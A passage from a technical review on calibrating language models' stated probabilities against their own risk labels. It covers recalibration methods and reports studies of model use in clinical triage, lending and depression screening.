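When a prompt asks for the chance of an event, a model could instead report its confidence in the risk label it chose. A "low" label reported with 90% would then seem to indicate more risk than a "high" label reported with 60%. Ranking patients by confidence in their labels, without converting it to the probability of the event, causes the same error. Kumaran studied answers to factual questions, so this extension to risk labels is a conjecture.

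### How to tell the causes apart

The causes predict different patterns in a set of labels and probabilities.

| Cause | Evidence that the effect exists | Expected pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Few round numbers | Observed in several models | Many ties, and small inversions that change between repeats |
| Label and number from different prompts | Shown by experiment for token probabilities | Inversions that remain after averaging |
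| Wording that affects all cases alike | Observed in Jev and Qwen | A shift that keeps the order intact |
| Wording that affects some cases more than others | Shown by experiment with irrelevant notes | Inversions that remain after averaging |
| Number reports commitment | Observed in eight models, with an experiment in one | Numbers that fit the labels better than the outcomes |

Averaging repeated answers removes inversions that come from random choices between round numbers. If inversions remain, the evaluator can remove irrelevant details from the case descriptions, or ask for the label and the probability in the same prompt, and see whether the inversions become rarer.

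In a negation pair, the probabilities of "X" and "not X" should sum to 1. Deviations from 1 can show whether a model's errors are a common shift or vary from case to case. In Li and colleagues' data, the sum exceeded 1 by an average of 0.054 for both Jev's probabilities and Qwen's stated ones. Jev's average distance from 1, ignoring direction, was only slightly larger (0.064), so most of its errors went the same way. Qwen's was 0.122, more than twice its average excess, so its errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out.

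Qwen's errors were also less frequent but larger. It used only eight different values in 960 stated probabilities, and 70% of its answers were 5% or 95%. Those two values add up to 100%, so the coarse scale made most pairs look perfectly consistent, but when Qwen chose the wrong end of the scale, the error was very large. An evaluator who looked only at the average shift would have judged the two models equally consistent.

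A shift common to all reported probabilities leaves label-order consistency unchanged but can still produce own-belief regret. Under the Bayesian Sampler with N = 8 and β = 1, a model whose belief about a patient's risk is 5% reports 14% on average. If the decision threshold is 10%, the label "low" fits the 5% belief but contradicts the reported 14%, and the regret is 0.04 on the probability scale.

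## What recalibration and finer scores can repair

Suppose a model reports 14% whenever its belief is 5%, and the belief is right. A user can then remove the conflict with the label "low" by changing every 14% to 5%. Recalibration estimates this kind of correction from data. Someone collects cases with known outcomes, fits a function from stated probabilities to observed frequencies, and applies it to new cases. This can improve calibration, but it does much less for ranking and can leave the numbers in conflict with the model's own labels. Papers on better confidence scores often treat calibration, ranking and agreement with labels as one goal, although a method can improve one of them while making another worse.

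### Maps that keep the order

Recalibration functions usually have to be non-decreasing, as *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) notes. Platt scaling, applied to a stated probability p, replaces it with

σ(a · ln(p/(1 − p)) + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Recalibration estimates the slope a and the intercept b from the labelled cases. Temperature scaling is the special case with b = 0 and a = 1/T, where the temperature T is positive. If a is positive, the function is strictly increasing, so recalibration preserves the order of the stated probabilities and every inverted pair stays inverted.

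The next table lists the six patients from the earlier example in order of stated probability and shows the results of applying several maps. Patients C and D are the inverted pair.

| Patient | A | B | D | C | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's label | low | low | high | low | high | high |
| Stated probability | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Temperature scaling, T = 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
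| Platt scaling, a = 1, b = −1 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Isotonic regression if D, E and F have the event | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Isotonic regression if C, E and F have the event | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A negative slope would put D above C, but it would also reverse the other eight pairs. Fitting to data normally gives a negative slope only if events become rarer as the stated probability rises.

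Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error. It starts from the outcomes (0 or 1) in order of stated probability, and wherever a value is higher than the next one, it replaces both with their average. It repeats this, averaging whole groups if necessary, until no value is higher than the next. Because the function never decreases, it cannot put D above C, whose stated probability is 0.05 higher. If D has a heart attack and C does not, their outcomes are 1 and 0, so both patients get 0.50 and the inversion becomes a tie. If C has the heart attack instead, the outcomes already rise with the stated probability, so nothing is averaged and the gap between C and D widens from 0.05 to 1.

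Six patients are far too few for this method. *Probability calibration*, a guide from the widely used software library scikit-learn, recommends isotonic regression when there are more than about 1,000 cases and warns that it can overfit small samples. The guide adds that the ties isotonic regression creates can change AUC. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that, on the data used for fitting, the new ROC curve is the convex hull of the old one, so AUC can't fall. If D, E and F in the table have the event, AUC rises from 8/9 to 8.5/9, but only because the pair C and D, now tied, counts as half right instead of wrong.

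The benefit of recalibration therefore depends on how well the model ranks patients. If a model already ranks them as well as possible, isotonic regression recovers the true probabilities, given enough data (*Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (2012)). Correcting a wrong ranking takes information beyond the single reported probability.

### Scores built from sub-questions

Extra information can come from the model itself. In their study of the score granularity gap, Sun and colleagues wrote ten yes-or-no sub-questions for each of three benchmarks. The model answered each sub-question in a separate call with a score between 0 and 1. A logistic regression, fitted on cases with known answers, then combined the ten scores into one probability, and temperature scaling adjusted the result. The method doesn't need token probabilities, but it needs ten calls per case and at least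 155 labelled examples.

The regression matters because the sub-questions can point in opposite directions. On the MNLI benchmark, the model judged whether one sentence follows from another, and "does not follow" was the positive class. A high score for shared meaning is then evidence against the positive class. Simply averaging the ten scores gave a PR-AUC of 0.46, compared with 0.91 for the regression. (PR-AUC is the area under a curve that plots the share of positive calls that are right against the share of positive cases found. Like AUC, it depends only on the ranking.)

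The new score can separate examples that were tied, as it did for two from MNLI. GPT-4o mini's answers implied an 85% chance of "does not follow" for both, although the sentence did follow in one of them. The regression gave that example 9% and the other 13%, which puts them in the right order. But both scores are below 50%, so both labels change to "follows", which is correct for the first example and wrong for the second.

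Across 25 combinations of model and benchmark, a single stated confidence gave a median of 6 usable thresholds (range 1 to 13), and the sub-question score gave a median of 228 (range 1 to 282). These counts are based on confidence in either label, so probabilities of 10% and 90% count as one level. A hospital that sets a threshold on the risk itself can distinguish the two, so it may have a few more than six options.

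The finer scores usually didn't rank cases better than the stated confidence did. The sub-question score had a higher PR-AUC in only 4 of the 25 combinations. PR-AUC rose from 0.80 to 0.91 for Llama 3.1 8B on MNLI but fell from 0.95 to 0.67 for GPT-4.1 mini on biomedical questions. A score combined in the same way from ten paraphrases of the original question ranked cases better than the stated confidence in 9 of the 25. Sun and colleagues found that combining queries mostly helped weaker models and could harm strong ones. Calibration error was lower than for the stated confidence in 15 of the 25 combinations.

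Weighting digits by their token probabilities recovers detail that the model has already computed. When Sun and colleagues asked for three decimals instead, ranking got worse in all six combinations they tested. In one, PR-AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.58.

### Discounting confidence when rivals also get it

A model that knows little about a subject may accept whatever claim it reads. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, give the example of a model that assigns 60% to the claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980, and also 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. Their method, DINCO, has the model generate rival answers and rate each one separately. It then computes

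normalised confidence = c₀ / max(1, c₀ + Σ wᵢcᵢ).

Here c₀ is the confidence in the model's answer and cᵢ the confidence in rival i. The weight wᵢ is small if a separate language model judges that the rival repeats another one or doesn't contradict the answer. With the two birth years and a weight of 1, the confidence becomes 0.6/1.2 = 0.50. DINCO averages this with the share of sampled answers that match the model's answer. If two of five sampled answers are 1980, the final score is 0.45.

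The method needs about ten calls per question but no labelled data. On trivia questions with Qwen3-8B, it lowered ECE from 0.240 to 0.097 and raised AUC from 0.817 to 0.879. These figures use the probability the model assigned to the token "yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. A version for models that reveal only text uses stated confidence instead, and its results were mixed. For GPT-4.1 on hard factual questions, its ECE of 0.161 was better than the 0.220 from repeated sampling alone, but its AUC of 0.605 was worse than repeated sampling's 0.750.

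DINCO can change the order of cases because the divisor differs from case to case. Suppose a model gives patient C a 35% chance of a heart attack and, asked separately, a 90% chance of no heart attack. For patient D, the answers are 30% and 70%. Dividing each patient's first answer by the sum of the two turns C's 35% into 0.35/1.25 = 28% and leaves D at 30%, so the pair is no longer inverted. With other numbers, it could create an inversion. Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested DINCO on factual questions and biographies, not risk labels.

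The correction also changes less when a model's probabilities already sum to about 1. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) reports on models trained to give calibrated decision probabilities. When researchers asked about each of several mutually exclusive options separately, the sum of the probabilities differed from 1 by an average of 0.25 in the model with 0.8 billion parameters and 0.04 in the one with 27 billion.

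### Correcting ordered categories

If the answer is one of several ordered categories, a model may consistently choose one that is too low or too high. Wang, Wang and Halgamuge (2026), in *CORDIAL*, correct such errors with 5 to 100 labelled texts and the model's token scores for every category. One version of the correction works as follows:

1. Soften or sharpen the model's distribution with a temperature, and compute its mean category m.
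2. Stretch and shift the mean to s · m + d.
3. Spread probability around the new centre in a bell shape, with a parameter κ that sets the width.
4. Mix the result with the overall frequencies of the categories, giving the model's reading a weight of ρ.

This correction differs from simpler ones, which only adjust how much to trust the model, because it includes the shift d. If a model always predicts two stars with high confidence when the reviewer gave three, trusting it less moves the prediction towards the average rating, whereas d can raise the prediction by one star.

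Wang and colleagues tested CORDIAL on product reviews and video transcripts with four models from 2024. The full method averages over many plausible values of the five parameters and blends in three standard calibrators. It had the lowest logarithmic loss of nine methods in 76 of 80 settings. With 20 labelled music reviews, its loss was 0.473, compared with 0.693 for temperature scaling and 1.339 without correction. Dirichlet calibration, which has 30 parameters on a five-star scale, did clearly better than CORDIAL only with 500 to 2,000 labels.

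Suppose that, for every category, one text is at least as likely as another to fall in that category or a higher one. The researchers also prove that the correction can't reverse this order if the temperature is held fixed. The guarantee doesn't extend to the three blended calibrators. With 20 labels, the full method noticeably reversed some neighbouring categories in up to 10% of fits, and Dirichlet calibration did so in 45% to 70%.

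If neither case is higher throughout, the order of their chances of a severe course can change. Suppose patient C has a 55% chance of a mild course, 10% of a moderate one and 35% of a severe one, and patient D has chances of 20%, 50% and 30%. C has the higher chance of a severe course, but D has the higher mean (1.1 against 0.8, with the categories numbered 0, 1 and 2). The steps above use only the mean, so with a temperature of 1 they give D the higher chance of a severe course. If the model had labelled C "low" and D "high", this would remove the inversion. Checking whether D really is at greater risk would require outcome data.

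### Training on outcomes

Developers can train a model to give better probabilities if they have access to its weights and enough past cases. *TRIAGE* does this for deaths and sepsis in hospital, using five sets of patient records. On one of these sets, two models gave very coarse probabilities when they answered without reasoning first. Seven values covered 75.3% of the estimates from gpt-oss-120b and 86.5% of those from Qwen3-14B.

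Token probabilities gave finer scores, except after ordinary reasoning. The models often ended their reasoning with a verdict such as "this patient is likely to die", after which the answer was nearly certain. For gpt-oss-120b, the more probable answer always had a token probability of at least 0.9998. The researchers therefore trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write the evidence for each outcome separately and then give the answer without a verdict. The risk score is the token probability of that answer. A second stage of training rewarded the model for giving higher scores to patients who had the event than to patients who did not.

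This second stage lowered the average ECE from 0.180 to 0.038 and raised the average PR-AUC from 0.553 to 0.574. Ordinary recalibration might have achieved some of the calibration gain, because the researchers had oversampled patients with the event, which tends to inflate probabilities. A strictly increasing map can't have produced the gain in PR-AUC. The trained model also ranked patients better than GPT-5.1's stated probabilities did on the two datasets where the researchers could test both. Its average PR-AUC was only 0.019 higher than that of the best specialised statistical model, and it took 167 milliseconds per patient, while the statistical model took less than 4.

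In *Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to state probabilities directly. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn risks that companies had disclosed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission into questions with deadlines, and to determine from later filings whether each event had happened. The training used 5,609 questions, with the negative Brier score as the reward.

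On 500 later questions, ECE fell from 0.142 to 0.029 and the Brier score from 0.238 to 0.198. Turtel and colleagues report that the model outperformed GPT-5, but its Brier score was 0.1979 and GPT-5's was 0.1986, a difference that could easily be chance. The Brier score combines calibration with resolution, and GPT-5 was less well calibrated (an ECE of 0.081), so its nearly equal score suggests that it separated events from non-events slightly better. Simple recalibration might have put it ahead. Turtel and colleagues did not report AUC, which would have helped settle this.

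### Evaluating a probability the provider hides

Many providers don't reveal token probabilities, but some let users add a constant to a token's score before the model picks its answer. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, use this option to test whether a hidden probability is at least a chosen threshold t. They add −ln(t/(1 − t)) to the score of "yes" and have the model choose the higher-scoring answer. The model then answers "yes" exactly when its original token probability for "yes" was at least t. For a threshold of 10%, the constant is ln 9, or about 2.2.

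One such answer per case is enough to estimate the average Brier score. The evaluator draws a random threshold T between 0 and 1 for each case and assigns a penalty of

- 2(1 − T) if the event happened and the answer was "no",
- 2T if the event did not happen and the answer was "yes",
- 0 otherwise.

These are twice the scaled penalties in Zhu and colleagues' calculation, so their average over all thresholds is the full Brier score. The random thresholds add noise, contributing a standard error of at most 0.018 with 1,000 cases.

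Plaud and colleagues also used single threshold answers to fit a temperature. Across four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, this achieved over 98% of the improvement available with full access to the probabilities. The method requires labelled cases, a yes-or-no question and a provider that offers a temperature setting. It evaluates the token probability, so it doesn't show whether the number a model writes is accurate. The fitted temperature also leaves the ranking unchanged.

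### What each study measured

In *A Calibrated Reflection Approach for Enhancing Confidence Estimation*, Bodhwani, Ling and colleagues (2025) asked older models for the probability of every label on a scale and took the label with the highest probability. On a set of customer conversations, telling the model to reflect on each label first improved ranking, raising AUC from 0.59 to 0.70, but worsened calibration, raising ECE from 0.17 to 0.30.

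| Method | Calibration | Ranking | Agreement with a separate label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-questions | ECE | PR-AUC | Not measured |
| DINCO | ECE | AUC | Not measured |
| CORDIAL | Logarithmic loss, which also reflects ranking | Only reversals between categories | Not measured |
| TRIAGE | ECE | AUC and PR-AUC | Not measured |
| Foresight Learning | ECE | Not measured | Not measured |
| One-bit queries | ECE and logarithmic loss | Unchanged by the fitted temperature | Not measured |
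| Reflection on each label | ECE | AUC | Certain by construction |

The last column is nearly empty because most of these methods have no separate label to compare with. Sun and colleagues, for example, derived labels from their scores with a cutoff of 0.5. For the single stated confidence, these labels matched the model's own in over 97% of cases, because the models rarely stated a confidence below 50% in the answer they had chosen.

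### Deriving the label from the number

The simplest way to remove a contradiction is to ignore the model's label and call a case "high" if its probability is above the decision threshold. No pair can then be inverted, and own-belief regret is zero at that threshold. For the six patients, a threshold of 25% changes C's label to "high", and a threshold of 40% changes D's to "low". Either change removes the contradiction, but neither shows which of the original entries was wrong.

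Turning a model's reported probabilities into labels with a threshold is safer after recalibration. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that applying the threshold implied by the misclassification costs to probabilities recalibrated with isotonic regression never does worse than applying it to the raw ones. The guarantee applies to the cases used to fit the regression, and it doesn't compare either method with the labels the model would have chosen itself.

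Labels derived from a model's stated probabilities may be better or worse than the labels it gives directly. In RiskEval, following its stated confidence would have helped GPT-5 nano on science questions but hurt it slightly on school mathematics. Noise in the probability can also change the derived label. If a model's answers about a patient average 35% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a single answer falls below a 25% threshold about 16% of the time. Averaging five answers reduces this to about 1%.

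The larger risk is that the model's label contains information that the number lacks. In the earlier example of 100 patients with a stated risk of 30%, 24 of the 40 whom the model diagnosed have the disease, but only 6 of the other 60 do. A rule based only on the number must treat all 100 alike. The next table gives the total penalty under three rules, scaled as before (t for a false alarm and 1 − t for a miss).

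| Decision threshold t | Label from the number | Model's own label | Label from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 6.5 | 3.5 |

At a threshold of 40%, using the stated probability of 30% alone puts everyone in the "low" group and misses all 30 cases of disease. At 5%, it rightly puts everyone in the "high" group, while the model's own labels miss six cases. The last column replaces the stated 30% with the observed rate of disease, which is 60% among the patients the model diagnosed and 10% among the others, and then applies the threshold. This matches the better of the other two rules at both thresholds.

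With labelled outcomes, an evaluator can estimate such a combination by logistic regression:

log-odds of the event = b + a · ln(p/(1 − p)) + c · h,

where h is 1 if the model's label is "high" and 0 if it is "low". Unlike ordinary Platt scaling, this can reverse an inverted pair. If a is 1, any c above about 0.23 puts patient D above patient C. The new number then agrees with the label partly because the label helped to produce it, so their agreement is no longer evidence that the model is consistent.

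None of the studies above tested this regression on risk labels, but the estimate of c would show whether deriving labels from the stated probability loses information. If c is close to zero and the estimate is precise, the label adds little to the probability, and a user can discard it. If c is clearly positive, the contradictions contain information about patients that a fixed threshold on the probability alone would lose.

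## Use in high-stakes classification

A stated probability that contradicts the model's label can still be useful, depending on how a hospital or lender uses it. Each common use requires a different property of the probability.

| Use | What the number must do | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking cases for review | Put cases that will have the event above cases that won't | AUC |
| Applying a fixed threshold | Match observed frequencies near the threshold | Calibration there, and the event rate on each side |
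| Deferring uncertain cases to a person | Separate labels that are probably wrong from labels that are probably right | AUC for right against wrong labels |
| Telling a person their risk | Match the frequency among similar people, for the event they care about | Calibration by subgroup |

A number can have any of these properties without agreeing with the model's own label, so label-order consistency needs a separate check.

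### Ranking cases for review

An insurer whose staff can examine 50 claims a week needs the 50 most suspicious ones, so only the order of the scores matters. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models rank cases, using 316 yes-or-no tasks built from 31 tables on subjects such as medicine, finance and transport. They turned up to 1,000 rows of each table into text and read the token probabilities of four models that newer ones have since overtaken. The models predicted the table's usual outcome, such as whether a patient has diabetes, in 31 tasks and a different column in the other 285.

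On the 31 main tasks, the median AUC was 0.82 for GPT-4o, 0.72 for GPT-4o mini and 0.71 for Llama 3.1 8B. Calibration was poor, with a median ECE of 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.17 for Llama. In many tasks, the scores were all off in the same direction, either too high or too low, which doesn't change the ranking.

AUC varied widely around the medians, from above 0.9 on some tasks to no better than guessing on others, even within one table. For GPT-4o mini, differences between tables explained only 19% of the variation in AUC. A hospital that finds good predictions of diabetes therefore can't assume that the same model will predict readmission well from the same records. Some of this variation arises because certain outcomes are hard for any method to predict. When Ren and colleagues divided each AUC by that of XGBoost, a standard statistical model trained on labelled cases, the share explained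 by the table rose to 53%.

A model that gives nearly everyone the same score probably ranks them badly, and this can be spotted without outcome data. The standard deviation of the scores explained 61% of the variation in AUC for GPT-4o and 27% for Llama. Among GPT-4o mini's tasks with a standard deviation of at least 0.4, the average AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.72 across all tasks. The smaller models' predictions of their own AUC were almost completely uninformative.

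A wide spread of scores is evidence of good ranking but not of calibration. If a calibrated score gave half the cases 10% and half 90%, it would have a standard deviation of 0.4 and an AUC of 0.90. An average AUC of 0.84 suggests many of the widely spread scores were too extreme. Ren and colleagues recommend checking the spread to discard unpromising tasks early, not as a substitute for labelled data.

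The best source of the probability may also depend on how it will be used. An older study, *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024), tested 17 models on whether US census respondents earned more than $50,000, given ten demographic facts about each person. It compared the token probabilities the models assigned to two answer letters with the probabilities they stated. The test covered 160,000 people. The next table shows four of the instruction-tuned models (models trained to follow requests).

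| Model | ECE, token | ECE, stated | AUC, token | AUC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

Stated probabilities were better calibrated, but token probabilities ranked people slightly better. *TRIAGE* cites earlier work that found the same ranking advantage across six open models and five medical datasets. XGBoost, trained on 1.5 million labelled respondents, did better than every language model at both ranking (an AUC of 0.90) and calibration (an ECE that rounds to zero).

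### Applying a fixed threshold

A model can rank people accurately by risk and still mislabel most of them at a fixed threshold. Gemma 7B's token probabilities had an AUC of 0.84, but they were above 50% for nearly everyone, so only 37% of the labels were correct when the threshold was 50%.

Suppose a hospital sends home every patient whose score is below a threshold t. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) splits the event rate among these patients into two parts:

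event rate below t = average score below t + average of (true risk − score) below t.

If the scores are calibrated, the average true risk of patients below a threshold equals their average score, so their event rate can't exceed the threshold. But if the patients below a 10% threshold have an average score of 4% and an average true risk of 13%, then 13% of them will have the event even though every score was below 10%. A hospital without calibrated scores can instead use a sample of patients with known outcomes to test whether the event rate below a proposed threshold stays within the hospital's limit.

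Recalibration doesn't always improve decisions made at a threshold. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* covers clinical predictions from three datasets, on sepsis, gastric cancer and acute leukaemia. The language models' raw probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, and recalibration brought their Brier scores to about the level of the best conventional models. The paper also reports net benefit, which counts correct alarms and subtracts false alarms, with each false alarm weighted by t/(1 − t), where t is the decision threshold. On the cancer and leukaemia data, Platt scaling reduced net benefit below that of the raw scores because it squeezed all the probabilities into a narrow range. If every patient's probability is between 45% and 55%, thresholds of 10% and 30% both flag everyone. Beta calibration, which fits a more flexible curve, gave the best results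 overall.

Lenders have an additional problem because they use probabilities to set prices. If a default would cost the lender $10,000, a stated risk of 8% implies an expected loss of $800, but a true risk of 12% implies $1,200. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) tested conventional credit models rather than language models. It recommends calibrating them before use and choosing the threshold from an explicit ratio of costs, which seemed to matter more than the choice among strong models.

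### Settings that change who is flagged

A threshold can also fail because of details that users never see. *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (Lin, 2026) applied 880 configurations to transcripts of 189 interviews. Each configuration combined one of 11 open models with a wording, an answer format, a choice of transcript and a way of calculating the score. The models estimated each participant's total on a questionnaire about eight depression symptoms, each rated from 0 to 3. A total of 10 or more counts as a positive screen, and 30% of the participants had one. Although the estimate is a symptom total rather than a probability, a fixed threshold poses the same problem for both.

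Configurations with nearly the same AUC could flag very different numbers of people. A typical configuration of Qwen2.5 7B had an AUC of 0.81, and one of Mistral 7B had 0.80. Among 100 people like those in the study, 30 with positive screens, the Qwen configuration would flag 24 people and miss 14 of the 30, while the Mistral configuration would flag 80 and miss 1. Most of this variation came from how much each configuration overestimated symptoms on average, which AUC doesn't measure.

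Lin compared two rules for turning token probabilities into a rating. One takes the most probable option and the other takes the probability-weighted average. Suppose a model gives ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 the probabilities 0.35, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20. The most probable rating is 0, while the average is 0.25 + 0.40 + 0.60 = 1.25. If all eight symptoms had these probabilities, the total would be 0 under the first rule, a clear negative screen, and 10 under the second, a positive screen.

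The rule mattered much less in practice than in this example. The next table shows the median share of screening decisions that changed when Lin altered one setting.

| Change | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Weighted average instead of most probable option | 4% |
| Asking the model to answer as a psychiatrist | 7% |
| Reversing the order of the answer letters | 20% |
| Running Qwen2.5 7B in compressed form with different software | 21% |
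| One overall rating instead of eight symptom ratings | 24% |
| A different model | 35% |

In another 86 interviews, the reading rule changed 3% of decisions. The weighted average also produces fewer ties, which helps a clinic that has to fill a fixed number of appointments.

Setting thresholds with local data reduced the disagreement. Two configurations with an AUC of at least 0.70 in a sample of 40 labelled participants disagreed on 40% of the remaining people. After Lin reset each threshold so that the share flagged matched the share of positive screens in the sample, disagreement fell to 20% and accuracy rose from 61% to 75%. That accuracy is modest, because flagging nobody would have been right for 70% of the participants. The median share of positive participants flagged fell from 83% to 56%. A rule designed to flag at least 80% of the labelled positives flagged 78% of positives in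 new cases, with an accuracy of 68%. The choice between these rules depends on how harmful a missed case would be, so calibration data alone can't settle it.

Resetting thresholds doesn't change how each configuration ranks people, so two configurations can still flag different people. Even when each flagged the same number of participants, pairs with good AUC classified 18% of participants differently. The models in Lin's study had at most 21 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first, so current frontier models may be less sensitive to these settings.

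### Failures caused by the answer format

Reversing the letters had an effect, which suggests that some apparent errors in judgment may come from the answer format. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. The tool had to answer with a letter from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). It recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies, but that figure is based on only four of the 60 cases.

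*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on the same 60 cases in two formats. The models had to choose a letter in one format and could answer freely in the other. Two other language models then converted the free answers into letters. Gemma 3 4B was right in 72% of cases when it answered freely and 55% when it chose a letter.

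The model answered fourteen cases correctly only in free text. In each, it had chosen the letter for seeing a doctor within a few weeks when the right answer was within 24 to 48 hours. The researchers then tried every other assignment of the four options to the letters, and average accuracy rose to 70%. Most of this model's apparent failure therefore came from how the options were originally assigned to letters.

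But models sometimes do better with letters than with free text. Gemma 3 12B was right in 82% of cases with letters and 72% without. Qwen3-8B also did better with letters, though its seven-point difference could be chance.

The researchers also looked for the stage at which the difference arises. A simple classifier could identify emergencies from a model's internal state while it read a case, with an AUC of at least 0.95 in both formats. Just before the model answered with a letter, the AUC fell to about 0.8 for Gemma 3 12B and to chance for Qwen. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the format affects how a model selects an answer rather than how it understands the case. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the request for a letter came after the case, so the model's state while reading the case could not differ between formats. The signal also weakened before free-text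 answers.

A companion study of frontier models found both kinds of distortion. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) first tested each model on one asthma emergency, 25 times in free text and 25 times with lettered answers. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models recommended emergency care every time in free text but chose the emergency letter only 4, 6 and 0 times, respectively. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

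On the original 60 cases, however, six frontier models scored slightly lower with free-text versions (78.7%) than with the original prompt (81.8%). In the four emergencies, their answers were not urgent enough 50% of the time in free text and 17% of the time with the original prompt. All the free-text answers that were not urgent enough recommended same-day care, which the judges scored as "24 to 48 hours" because that was the closest category short of the emergency department.

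An evaluator who finds an inverted pair should also ask for the label in free text. If the inversion disappears, the answer format probably caused it.

### Deferring uncertain cases to a person

A clinic can let a model classify the clear cases and send the uncertain ones to a doctor. This works if the model's confidence separates right labels from wrong ones. In Ren and colleagues' tasks, the distance of a score from 50% predicted whether the label was right with an AUC between about 0.4 and 0.9. The distance predicted correctness best on the tasks where the model also ranked cases well.

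Distance from 50% is the wrong measure of how borderline a case is if the decision threshold is somewhere else. With a 10% threshold, a patient at 45% is clearly "high" and a patient at 9% is borderline, so the clinic should defer the patient at 9%.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can provide a better signal than a single stated confidence. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave four models 94 multiple-choice cases with images and asked each question 20 times. Their combined score for an answer is the share of repeats that gave that answer, multiplied by the average confidence stated for it. An answer given 12 times out of 20 with an average confidence of 80% scores 48%. The AUC in the next table measures how well each signal separated right answers from wrong ones.

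| Model | AUC, first stated confidence | AUC, share of repeats | AUC, combined | ECE, first stated confidence | ECE, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.19 |

For the older GPT-4o, no signal had an AUC above 0.63. Repetition clearly helped with Gemini, whose first stated confidence was nearly useless. The other differences are small for a sample of 94 cases. Some of the improvement in calibration is automatic, because the combined score can never exceed the average stated confidence, which lowers an overconfident model's numbers.

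Confidence in a risk estimate is harder to evaluate than confidence in an answer. In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues (2026) studied 216 patients with bleeding around the brain. At three points in each patient's care, GPT-5.5 Thinking estimated the risk of a later loss of blood supply to the brain, giving a category (low, moderate or high), a probability and its confidence in the estimate. Its AUC was 0.70 to 0.75, close to two specialists' 0.71 to 0.76.

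About a quarter of the model's high-confidence predictions were wrong, and Ay and colleagues conclude that its confidence was unreliable. But the share of wrong predictions can't show whether confidence in a risk estimate was justified, because a model can be rightly confident that a patient's risk is 25% and the patient may still have the complication. The same records are enough to count inverted pairs, although the model gave the category and the probability in one answer.

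Deferral can also affect a disproportionate share of the people who need help. Lin deferred participants on whom fewer than 80% of the recalibrated configurations agreed. The majority vote was right for 86% of those who remained, compared with 78% of all participants. On average, 21 of 45 people with positive screens were deferred, compared with 22 of 104 without. Whether deferral is worthwhile depends on how soon a clinician sees the deferred people, and Lin's study did not account for the resources needed for review or the harm from delay.

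### Telling a person their risk

A patient who hears "30%" will assume it describes people like them. An overall calibration check can't guarantee that it does. If a model gives everyone 30%, and the event occurs in 20% of women and 40% of men, the model is perfectly calibrated in a group with equal numbers of women and men, but it overestimates the risk for women and underestimates it for men.

Cruz and colleagues found such differences in the census data. For the same true chance of a high income, Mixtral 8x22B gave Black respondents scores that averaged 17 percentage points lower than those it gave Asian respondents. The gap was 13 points for Yi 34B. These were the two worst of the 17 models, and most of the others showed no gap of this size.

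The probability also has to be for the right event. Suppose 100 patients would each have a 60% chance of a complication without treatment. Doctors treat 90 of them, which cuts their risk to 10%. The hospital then records about 9 complications among the treated patients and 6 among the others, or 15 in all. A score of 15% is calibrated to these records, but a patient deciding whether to refuse treatment needs to know that the risk without it is 60%.

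*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested whether language models account for past interventions when they write code for a risk model. The task was to predict what would happen without an intervention, using records in which some people had received one. Eleven models produced 9,240 responses about child welfare, healthcare and job training. The study did not test probabilities that the models state themselves.

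Without a hint, the five newest models used a suitable procedure in 23% of the child-welfare responses, 2% of the healthcare responses and 78% of the employment responses. When the prompt explained in plain language how past decisions affected outcomes, the share rose to at least 99% in all three settings. In 57% of the child-welfare responses without a hint, the models mentioned the problem but did not correct for it in the code. The healthcare failures may matter less than their number suggests, because fewer than 1% of the patients in those records had received the intervention.

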